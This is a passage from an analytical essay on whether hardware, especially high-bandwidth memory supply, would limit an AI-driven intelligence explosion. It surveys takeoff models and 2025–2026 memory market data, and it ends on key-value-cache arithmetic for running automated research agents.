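Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If methods became 30 times more efficient, a developer could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. The drawback is that software would improve less with each run. Davidson has estimated that retraining would make the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. Developers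 might also avoid some of the delay by improving existing models without retraining them from scratch.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats this delay as central. He defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the loop, and shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Equations like Eth and Davidson's leave out the generation time, so they make this kind of growth look easier to reach than it is. Ord expects that any period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the loop.

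That limits only the most extreme outcomes, which hardly anyone predicts. If the generation time stopped falling at two weeks, developers could still produce 26 generations of AI in a year. Ord also notes that the models may underestimate how fast AI could improve, because most of them count only gains in efficiency, while real developers could choose to make their AIs more intelligent whenever that helped more.

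### How large and how fast

An r above 1 means that progress speeds up, but r alone doesn't determine by how much or for how long. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combine r in a model with two other uncertain quantities: how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They use a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and run the model many times with different values.

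They estimate about a 60% chance that the episode would pack more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would pack in more than ten. A year of progress here means total progress at recent rates, from both hardware and software, although in the model all of the episode's progress comes from software. On these figures, a large but limited jump is more likely than either a fizzle or a leap to the limits of what is possible.

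The location of those limits is the least certain part. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate on interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. When readers objected online that the range was too narrow, one of the two agreed it should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

Eth and Davidson returned to the question in a 2026 paper with Chan and colleagues. They calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. With r at 1.9, reaching that pace takes seven doublings of software, roughly a 130-fold improvement, but with r at 1.2 it takes 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, and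 r would have to stay at that level throughout.

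## The case that AI would speed up hardware production too

AI that could do AI research could probably also learn to do much of the work people now do to design chips and build factories. On this view, hardware would slow an explosion at first but later speed it up, whereas both cases so far assume that AI has to wait for hardware. A software explosion that died out might then be only the first stage of a longer one.

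### Three loops and three explosions

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI automates. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software. In the chip technology loop, it takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced processors) and ASML (the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on silicon), so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run more factories, so the number of chips rises.

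| Loop | Main delay | Chance it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (months) | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making a stock of new chips (many months) | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building factories (years) | 80% | 10^5 |

Forethought expects the software loop to start first, followed by chip research and then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate all the data they need to automate it. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on know-how that specialists pass on to apprentices. Production also needs capable robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

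Forethought calls the result a software explosion if the software loop is strong enough by itself, an AI-technology explosion if better chip designs are also needed, and a full-stack explosion if more factories are needed as well. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% with the software and chip technology loops combined and 90% with all three loops. These very rough odds assume full automation and leave out regulation and war.

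The slowest loop is the most likely to produce accelerating growth because robots could copy themselves. If they can build everything a factory needs, including more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles output, which is enough for steady exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate. Scarcer ores would slow growth, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

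The room for improvement in the table is how much each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits. Most of these limits are too distant to affect the next few years. Chip technology may be the exception, because Forethought expects only about a 100-fold gain from the current kind of chip. The rest of the millionfold gain would need technology close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use to erase a bit. A 100-fold gain is fewer than seven doublings, so a fast chip technology loop could soon need new kinds of chips, and probably new factory equipment to make them.

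Forethought finds several sequences plausible. In one, a rapid software explosion slows down after a thousandfold gain, and the hardware feedback loops drive later progress. In another, software and chip design never accelerate without new factories. A full-stack explosion then begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and eventually reaches doubling times of months. In that case, hardware supply would limit the pace for years, much as the sceptics expect, but it would not prevent the explosion.

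### An early model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put software, hardware and money into a single simulation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His answer depends on the effective compute in the largest training run:

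Effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess was that automating everything would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating a fifth. If human effort alone raised effective compute about threefold a year, that increase would take eight years. In a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks, it took 12 years without help from AI and about five with it. When he varied the assumptions, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

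In his data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research went with about five doublings of computation per dollar, compared with about 1.25 doublings for software. Chip companies have had to keep increasing their research to maintain progress, but each increase has produced large gains.

However, AI would supply only the thinking, and chip research also uses laboratories and expensive machines. If these inputs combine according to a Cobb-Douglas function, the return to thinking alone stays above 1 as long as thinking makes up more than a fifth of the input. If they are harder to substitute for each other, there is a limit to how much extra thinking alone can speed up research. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI researchers with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

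In the simulations, the median doubling time for the newest chips' computation per dollar is 3.1 years a decade before full automation, 1.2 years when full automation is two years away, and about four months when it is one year away. These chips reach the market about a year after the research behind them, on average, and take months or years more to become a large part of the world's computing power. The one-year average covers both improvements that existing factories can adopt and those that need new factories. If the delay were longer, software would account for more of the early acceleration.

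Factories might also be slow to adopt AI. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson tentatively guesses that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of them to doing over 95%. He expects AI research to adopt AI much faster than the wider economy. Chip factories and their suppliers would probably adopt it at a speed somewhere in between.

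### Weak loops that reinforce each other

Software and hardware progress might sustain an acceleration together even if each is too slow to sustain one alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study this by modeling a network of industries in which research in one makes research in others more productive.

A two-sector example shows how it works. Suppose AI does all the research on software, S, and on hardware, H, and splits its effort evenly between them. The amount of AI labour is proportional to S × H, because better software and more hardware both let more AI researchers run. Let the return to research be 0.7 for software and 0.6 for hardware. If R is the cumulative research on each, then:

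S = R^0.7, H = R^0.6, so S × H = R^1.3

Both returns are below 1, so each loop would slow down if the other made no progress. Together they accelerate, because in this simple set-up the returns sum to 1.3, which is above 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of effective compute takes if the first takes 12.

| Doubling | Only software improves | Only hardware improves | Both improve |
|---|---|---|---|
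| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 16 | 19 | 10 |
| 3rd | 22 | 30 | 9 |
| 4th | 29 | 48 | 7 |
| 5th | 39 | 76 | 6 |
| Total | 119 | 185 | 45 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the general test for whether growth accelerates. The entries of a matrix M measure how strongly a 1% increase in each input speeds up additions to every input, including itself. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. In the example, the rows of M are (0.57, 1) and (1, 0.33). The separate loops, with strengths of 0.57 and 0.33, are each too weak to accelerate growth alone, but the dominant eigenvalue is 1.46, so growth accelerates.

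The example leaves out delays, which matter more as growth speeds up. With both sectors improving, the fifth doubling begins after a little over three years. If hardware took a year to get from the laboratory to the data centre, the chips arriving then would be based on research from the third doubling. Growth would still accelerate for a time, but more slowly than in the table.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth heads towards infinity at a fixed date. Growth can't become infinite, so the result is better read as a sign that a little automation in other sectors could greatly strengthen the software loop. They add that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, but that is a demanding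 condition when the remaining tasks include building factories. The result doesn't independently confirm the 2023 framework or Forethought's odds, because Davidson worked on all three.

### The money loop

The financial loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips, can strengthen the other loops before robots build anything. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens inside individual AI companies and doesn't require a visible effect on the whole economy. In their model, the loop through training compute and data can accelerate by itself, without better algorithms, if increasing both by 1% raises output by more than 1%.

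The model assumes, though, that additions to compute rise in proportion to output, and that a company can buy more chips without much affecting their price. That is reasonable for one company, but not for all of them at once when supply is inelastic. If the whole industry doubles its spending and prices rise by half, it gets only a third more chips. The rest of the extra money goes to suppliers through higher prices. They may spend it on new factories, so the money loop would still increase supply, but only once the factories are built, which takes years. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop and leave them out of their main calculation.

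### What more thinking could shorten

The case for a hardware loop depends on how much of chipmaking is thinking. Chip design is mostly thinking. Engineers write the circuit as code, simulate it and check it for errors, and large numbers of AI agents could do much of this in parallel. But a factory then has to make the chip, and faults that appear only in silicon can send the engineers back to the design. If design took 18 months and production 12, instant design would cut the total from 30 months to 12, making the whole process only two and a half times as fast.

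AI already does some of this work. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that generates and tests many versions of a program, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's forthcoming AI chips. Google's engineers confirmed that the change was correct, though conventional design software later in the process found the same saving. AlphaEvolve's larger measured gains came from software. A better way of scheduling jobs recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and faster code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The scheduling gain has the same effect as adding a small number of chips, but none of these results shows how much sooner AI can get a new chip into production.

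To tune a manufacturing process, engineers have to process wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) at different temperatures, gas flows and exposure times, and measure the results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up research less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, a description that fits process tuning well. Extra researchers also help less when each trial depends on the result of the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a similar problem for the standard models of an intelligence explosion.

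AI could still choose better trials and learn more from each, and small improvements can add up, especially in high-bandwidth memory. Suppose a stack has 12 layers and one bad layer ruins it. If each layer works 98% of the time, about 78% of stacks work. At 99%, about 89% do, so the same factory ships 13% more memory. But such gains run out as the failure rate approaches zero, so they can't drive growth for long.

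Processing a wafer takes months and involves hundreds of steps. Machines repeatedly coat it, print a pattern, etch material away and heat it. Chemistry and machine design limit the speed of each step. Wafers also spend time queueing, which better scheduling could reduce. Shorter queues would deliver each chip sooner, but a factory's monthly output would still depend on its most heavily used machines.

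A bigger increase in output takes more machines and buildings. AI could plan construction, find mistakes before builders pour the concrete and help prepare permit applications, and robots could work through the night. Officials would still have to approve the permits, and concrete would still need time to set. A few suppliers make the most advanced machines, and they may need larger factories and more parts from their own suppliers before they can deliver more. Speeding up one company's work achieves little if that company then waits longer for another's, so automating the chip industry means automating much of the industry around it.

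### An industrial explosion

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that this wider automation could happen quickly. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also control robots, because doing every remote job already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for decades, but they couldn't see or think. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

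Binder estimates how fast a robot economy could grow. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry uses. He then applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together if they put their output into more capacity. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots did the work, output could double about every year with the production methods of 2017, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

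Those rates apply to an economy that is already automated. Binder also modelled the transition and found that total production would take several years to double. Machine tools would be scarce at first, and electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

He answers several objections. If robots could do only 19 tasks out of 20, people could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Mining is only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would slow growth very little. He doubts that regulation could do more than delay the build-out, because any country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer than its rivals. This last reply is the weakest. It may be right over decades, but AI developers who need chips from a particular country can't simply move its factories to a more permissive one.

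Many economists expect far less. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American output over a decade, and objects that it effectively assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level. But some economists take full automation seriously. In a review of economic research on the subject, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if AI did no research, while automating research alone might not.

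The input-output method has a good record with ordinary goods. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. It is much less suited to finding a shortage of one specialised product. Even when the economy is divided into 402 industries, each one combines companies that make very different things. The tables can show that the economy makes enough machinery in total while the machine that a memory factory needs is sold out for years. Binder's annual doubling is therefore better evidence about what an automated economy could eventually do than about the supply of AI hardware in that economy's first few years.

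80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the feedback loops outside algorithmic research may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for the algorithmic one. Binder's transition is fast by historical standards, but doubling electricity generation in four years is still much too slow to supply a software explosion that lasts less than a year. Until hardware production sped up, the acceleration would have to come from algorithms alone, using the hardware that existing factories could deliver.

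## How fast the supply of memory and AI chips can grow

Memory was probably the scarcest product of those factories in late 2026. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from three companies, Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The same three make more than 90% of the world's DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of phones, laptops and servers, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. HBM also consists of DRAM chips, so it needs the same wafers as ordinary memory, and in the short run making more of one means making less of the other.

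### From wafer to stack

A DRAM factory, or fab, spends months building memory cells on each wafer. For HBM, the manufacturer also etches thousands of tiny holes through every chip and fills them with copper so that signals can travel vertically. It grinds the wafer very thin, tests the chips and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, a chip that passes data between the stack and the processor. Heat and pressure bond the layers. For taller stacks, Samsung has shown hybrid copper bonding, which joins the copper contacts directly. According to DIGITIMES, Samsung says this allows 16 or more layers. After more tests, the stacks go to a packaging plant, which mounts them beside the processor on a thin sheet of silicon wiring. If a stack fails after that, the manufacturer may have to throw away a working processor with it.

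A bit of HBM uses more wafer than a bit of ordinary DRAM, partly because the vertical connections take up space that could have held memory cells. More of the chips are also faulty. The market research firm TrendForce reported in *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) that HBM needed 60% more wafer area and that only 50% to 60% of the output worked. If 90% of ordinary chips work and 55% of HBM does, HBM uses about 2.6 times as much wafer for the same amount of working memory.

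That ratio has since risen. A Micron executive put it at more than three and said it rises with each generation (S&P Global, 2026). HBM4, which entered mass production in 2026, has larger chips than its predecessor, HBM3E, because it has many more connections. Samsung expects the next two generations to have even larger chips and to need extra steps to lay down metal wiring (Kwon, *Samsung: Next Year's HBM Sold Out*, 2026).

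TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of the three companies' DRAM wafers and its share of the memory they produce. The last column of the table follows from those two shares.

| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Wafer per bit, relative to ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
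| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

On these figures, raising HBM's share of wafers from 22% to 30% would cut the total number of bits from the same wafers by about 6%. Dong reports in *SK hynix Call: Demand Is Twice Supply* (2026) that SK hynix's managers have used this kind of reasoning to argue that more fabs do not automatically mean more supply. They want to calm investors who fear a glut, but the arithmetic supports their argument, because the first few per cent of any new capacity only replaces the bits lost to HBM.

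### What the three makers ship

Memory companies seldom publish their HBM output, and press reports sometimes get the units wrong. The industry counts in gigabits, eight to the gigabyte. In March 2026, GMT8 Press' *Samsung Electronics' HBM shipments in 2026 are expected to exceed 100 billion* (2026) gave a figure of 10 billion gigabits in its text, a tenth of the number in its headline. Ten billion gigabits is 1.25 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), enough for about 4.3 million processors with 288 gigabytes each. The headline figure would be 12.5 exabytes. The smaller figure must be right, because industry experts cited in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) projected that the world's cloud data centres would use about 3 exabytes of high-speed memory in 2026.

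Samsung planned to more than triple its HBM production in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway* (2026). That implies it produced about 0.4 exabytes in 2025. Samsung aims to double shipments in 2027, which would bring them to about 2.5 exabytes. It has already sold all of its 2027 output.

TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June that a technical fault had delayed SK hynix's mass production of HBM4 to the third quarter, and that the company had moved capacity to ordinary memory in the meantime. TrendForce still expected SK hynix to lead the industry in HBM output for 2026. The company has agreed volumes and prices with its main customers for 2027 but has not disclosed them. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's newest processors in March 2026, though in June it was still using most of its HBM capacity to make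 HBM3E.

IntuitionLabs reports that TrendForce estimated industry-wide demand for HBM, measured in bits, grew by more than 130% in 2025 and would grow by more than 70% in 2026. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) projects that HBM shipments will rise by 50% to 60% in 2027. If Samsung makes a third of the world's HBM and doubles its shipments, the other two makers' combined shipments need to grow by only 25% to 40% to meet that projection.

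Shipments growing 50% to 60% a year double every 18 to 20 months. Hardly any other heavy industry grows that fast, but this is still much slower than the doubling time of a month or two that Eth and Davidson guess for software once AI does the research.

### What makers can do within months

The quickest way to get more HBM is to start fewer wafers of ordinary DRAM and more of HBM, provided the company has enough equipment to drill and stack the chips. Much of the growth expected in 2027 comes from this. If the total number of wafers stayed the same, raising HBM's share from 22% to 30% would mean 36% more HBM wafers, which is more than half of the 50% to 60% growth in shipments that TrendForce projects. (The comparison is rough, because the wafer shares are for the end of each year and the shipments are for the whole year.)

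AI companies can't repeat this for long. If the three makers turned every DRAM wafer over to HBM at the end of 2027, they would make about 3.3 times as much HBM, which is less than two doublings. But nobody could then build an AI server, because AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. CSIS reports projections that data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's memory in 2026, while *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, also from CSIS, cites a range of 50% to 70%. Taking all the memory that now goes into phones, cars and laptops would increase data centres' supply by only 43% if their share is 70%, and would double it if their share is 50%.

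Memory makers also do not always want to switch wafers to HBM. They agree HBM prices with buyers a year at a time, and ordinary memory prices rose so fast that in the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of server DRAM began to bring in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. TrendForce therefore expected makers to divide their wafers according to the HBM prices they could get for 2027. SK hynix says the HBM prices it has now agreed for 2027 will narrow the gap in profitability (Park, *SK hynix: Next Year's HBM Prices and Volumes Agreed*, 2026). AI developers are to some extent bidding against themselves, since the server memory that competes with HBM for wafers often ends up in the same data centres.

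Manufacturers also get more memory from the same wafers when yields improve, meaning that a larger share of chips and stacks work. By October 2026 SK hynix's HBM4 yields had passed its target and the company had set a higher one, according to Kwon and Park in *SK hynix: DRAM and HBM Sold Out to 2029* (2026). But each generation brings new problems. SK hynix had only just got past its HBM4 delay, and in August TrendForce was unsure when the 12-layer version of HBM4E, the next generation, would pass customers' tests. Manufacturers have to keep improving yields partly to make up for the harder designs.

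### What takes years

A memory maker can get more bits from each wafer by moving to a denser manufacturing process, or process more wafers by adding machines. New machines need space in a cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in the air, and in 2026 memory makers were short of that space. Micron said in December 2025 that it planned to get as much as possible from its existing plants, expand production on its newest processes and invest in new cleanroom space.

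SK hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea, shows how fast a company can build when it is in a hurry. In October 2024, SK hynix expected the fab to contribute to DRAM production from 2026. A year later, after two years of construction, the company opened it ahead of schedule and moved in the first machines, according to Asia Business Daily's *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027*. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that the company expected M15X to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. On that schedule, going from the start of construction to full output would take a little over three years, including about 14 months to install and tune the machines.

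Micron's first new fab in Idaho is on a slower schedule. In September 2025, Micron expected the fab to produce its first wafers in the second half of 2027. If it then takes about as long as M15X to fill up, it will reach full output in the second half of 2028. Micron had just begun designing a second Idaho fab, which it expected to add capacity only after 2028, so the extra memory would arrive at least three years after design began. At its planned New York site, which was further behind, Micron had finished the first phases of an environmental study and was still working towards preparing the ground.

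CSIS puts the cost of a new memory fab at $15 billion to $20 billion. Memory makers can afford that with their 2026 profits, but the risk is that a fab they approve during a shortage won't open until there is a glut.

To reduce that risk, SK hynix is building the frames of its next fabs early, including those at its large new site in Yongin, but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. This could let supply respond much faster. M15X's record suggests that SK hynix could bring an empty hall to full production in a little over a year, if the machine makers could deliver. There were few such halls in late 2026, though there may be several three years from now. Digital Today reported in April that most of the new lines would reach full-scale production only in 2027 or 2028.

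### What prices and contracts reveal

Memory supply can't respond quickly to demand, since even a sharp rise in price did not bring out a lot more memory. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Herbst's *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026).

Economists measure how strongly supply responds to price with the price elasticity of supply, the percentage rise in output divided by the percentage rise in price. S&P Global (2026) reports that in March 2026 analysts expected SK hynix's average price for ordinary DRAM to rise by 265% that year and its revenue from ordinary DRAM to rise by 362%. Revenue is price times volume, so volume would rise by a factor of 4.62/3.65, or about 27%. Dividing 27 by 265 gives an elasticity of about 0.1. The true response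 to price was probably smaller, because SK hynix would have increased its shipments in 2026 even at the old price, using capacity it had planned years before.

Samsung's average DRAM price also rose faster than its shipments in the third quarter of 2026, by 20% compared with less than 10%, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *Samsung's 2027 HBM Capacity Sold Out* (2026). But Samsung expected to ship 15% to 20% more in the fourth quarter, and SK hynix forecast an increase of about 25%. These are large increases for three months, and they suggest that supply is not fixed. Some of SK hynix's increase probably comes from M15X, a factory it began building long before prices rose.

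Large memory buyers have good access to market information, and their long-term contracts suggest that they don't expect memory chips to be plentiful in 2029. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices move with the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits. Counting orders still under negotiation, SK hynix described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out to 2029, and said that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Samsung had signed 10 large customers and was negotiating with 10 more.

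"Twice what it could supply" may overstate real demand, since customers in a shortage often ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough. But some smaller buyers can't get even the amounts they have contracts for. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory products company Team Group, said the company had to buy part of its supply on the open market, at 30% to 50% above contract prices.

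Physics and construction schedules explain only part of this inelasticity. The research firm IDC (2026) describes supply as "more controlled than constrained", because the makers remember earlier gluts and are deliberately holding back. SK hynix's spending fits that description. It planned to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders, compared with planned spending of at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Much of the payout came from a one-off investment gain, but the company also made 83 trillion won in operating profit in a single quarter, so it was not short of money for fabs.

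This affects how well the 2026 evidence applies to an intelligence explosion. Factories take time to build and equip, but makers' reluctance to risk a glut could disappear quickly if a government or a very rich AI developer promised to buy everything they made. Such a promise would change supply little in the first year, but after two or three years supply might be much higher than the makers' own plans suggest.

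### Shortage or glut

Published forecasts disagree about when the shortage will end, and most of the forecasters have something to gain. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. On the day the company listed its shares on Nasdaq, its chief executive called 2027 the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). A forecast of a long shortage would please new shareholders, and it also encourages customers to sign five-year contracts. Samsung, which cites outside research firms, expects supply to stay tight in 2028.

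Team Group's Chen doesn't expect supply to meet demand before the second half of 2028. His company buys chips rather than making them, so he doesn't have a chipmaker's stake in the forecast. But the company's gross margin rose to 49% as prices increased, and his warning that soon "even money can't buy goods" gives customers a reason to order early.

By contrast, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reported in July that investors had begun to wonder whether record spending on data centres could end in oversupply. The article, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026), noted that SK hynix's Yongin site could add to supply from 2028. DIGITIMES does not sell memory, but investors' worries are weaker evidence than a count of wafers would be. *Global RAM Shortage and Price Hikes*, from the British research institute BISI, describes oversupply in 2028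 or 2029 as a realistic possibility if demand from AI moderates while capacity grows.

Past memory booms suggest that prices will fall. Memory has been the most cyclical part of the chip industry, according to Fortune (2026). When prices jump, every maker invests at once, and prices collapse when all the new supply arrives together. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and has warned that memory booms have always ended when such supply arrived. Many investors seem to agree with him, since SK hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak in late October 2026.

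The main argument that this time is different is that the long contracts may moderate the usual swings, as TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests. TechInsights also expects the three makers to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Profits that large give every maker, including newcomers, a strong reason to add capacity. The Chinese company CXMT is already the fourth-largest DRAM maker, and Apple has asked the US government to allow limited use of Chinese memory, which the three established makers oppose. If CXMT supplied more of the memory for the world's phones and laptops, the others could use more of their wafers for HBM. American policy towards Chinese memory could therefore affect AI hardware even if no American data centre used Chinese chips.

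Forecasters have also been wrong about this market. TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns* reports a TrendForce forecast that HBM would make up 10% of DRAM output in 2025. The actual share was about 8%, and the feared oversupply never came. Forecasts for 2030 deserve even less confidence.

Almost all forecasters expect a lot of new capacity in 2027 and 2028, but they disagree about whether AI companies will still want all of it. A glut would make memory cheap and leave makers with idle lines they could restart in months. If AI became able to automate research then, hardware would limit an intelligence explosion less than at any time since the shortage began. A shortage that lasts until 2030 would be safer in this respect, but it would also leave most of the available memory with the few companies that could pay for it.

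### Processors, packaging and lithography

More memory is useful only if there are processors to attach it to. TSMC's most advanced production lines serve phones and laptops as well as AI. Fusion Worldwide, a distributor of electronic components, lists TSMC's newest lines among the tight points in the supply chain through 2027. Distributors benefit when their customers worry about shortages, but Samsung also expects demand for its processor business in 2027 to exceed the capacity of all its lines at the 8-nanometre process and below (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). Samsung's first fab in Taylor, Texas, had only begun to receive machines in October 2026.

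CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method for mounting HBM beside a processor, has been a well-known bottleneck in AI hardware for years, and Fusion Worldwide still counts it among the most important. Packaging plants don't need the most advanced chipmaking equipment, so companies can generally expand them faster than fabs. Samsung was considering more capacity for both.

Only ASML makes the most advanced circuit-printing (lithography) machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Processor makers have used EUV for years, and memory makers now need it too. Micron installed its first EUV machine in Japan in 2025 to make its newest type of DRAM. In a rush to build memory fabs, memory makers would therefore compete with processor makers for the same machines. HBM4 production also overlaps with processor production, because Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its processor lines with a 4-nanometre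 process. According to Deloitte, AI is raising demand for products including EUV machines and test equipment. SEMI, the chip equipment makers' trade association, warns that some materials, such as the light-sensitive coatings for EUV, could run short before the machines do.

Nvidia's response to the shortage is the best evidence that memory was the tightest of these. Nvidia had designed its next processor, the Rubin Ultra, with 384 gigabytes of HBM in 12-layer stacks. In the third quarter of 2026 it began to consider eight-layer stacks, according to TrendForce. With the same memory chips, each processor would have only 256 gigabytes, but the available supply would be enough for 50% more processors. If processors or packaging were scarcer than memory, a company would be more likely to put as much memory as possible on each processor it could get. Nvidia also halved the amount of ordinary memory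 in its Vera Rubin modules, and several cloud companies were considering less HBM for the AI chips they design themselves.

SK hynix gave investors the same explanation, saying that customers were choosing shorter stacks to build more AI systems from a limited supply, as Kwon reports in *SK hynix: Cut From 12 to 8 Layers Due to Supply Shortage* (2026). TrendForce gives a slightly different account, in which Nvidia mainly wanted faster memory, with shipping more processors a secondary goal, and acted partly because it doubted that 12-layer HBM4E would be ready. Both accounts trace the change to memory supply. Packaging and lithography have no published market prices to compare with the jump in DRAM prices, so it is hard to tell how far behind memory they were as constraints.

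Using shorter stacks can also shift the shortage from memory to other parts. Spreading the same memory over 50% more stacks takes 50% more base dies and more bonding, testing and packaging, and each extra AI system needs its own processors. SK hynix says it has planned for its share of that work. If TSMC can't supply the rest, processors or packaging will replace memory as the limit well before the new fabs open.

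## How many AI researchers the existing memory can run

Until new memory factories open, developers have to fit their automated researchers into the memory that today's factories can supply. The number that fit depends on how much memory each one uses, and engineers have already found ways to greatly reduce that memory use.

### Limits on the number and speed of agents

When a language model writes a token, it draws on every earlier token in its context, which is the text it is working from. For each earlier token, every layer of the model has computed a key, which determines when that token is relevant, and a value, which carries its information. Recomputing these lists of numbers for every new token would waste a lot of work, so the processors keep them in HBM. This store, the key-value cache, grows with every token that the agent reads or writes. In most designs, the number of bytes per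 token is:

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and a head is one of several sets of keys and values within a layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with eight heads of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. That makes 516 kilobytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context, about as much text as a short novel, needs 52 gigabytes for its cache.

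The memory left over after loading the model's weights limits how many agents can work at once:

agents at once ≤ (memory − model weights) ÷ cache per agent

The speed at which the processors can read that memory limits how fast each agent can write:

tokens per second per agent ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For a lone agent, those bytes are the weights plus its cache. When many agents share the hardware, which engineers call batching, the processors read the weights once for all of them but still read each agent's cache separately. A single pass through the weights and N caches therefore produces one token for each of N agents.

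### A worked example

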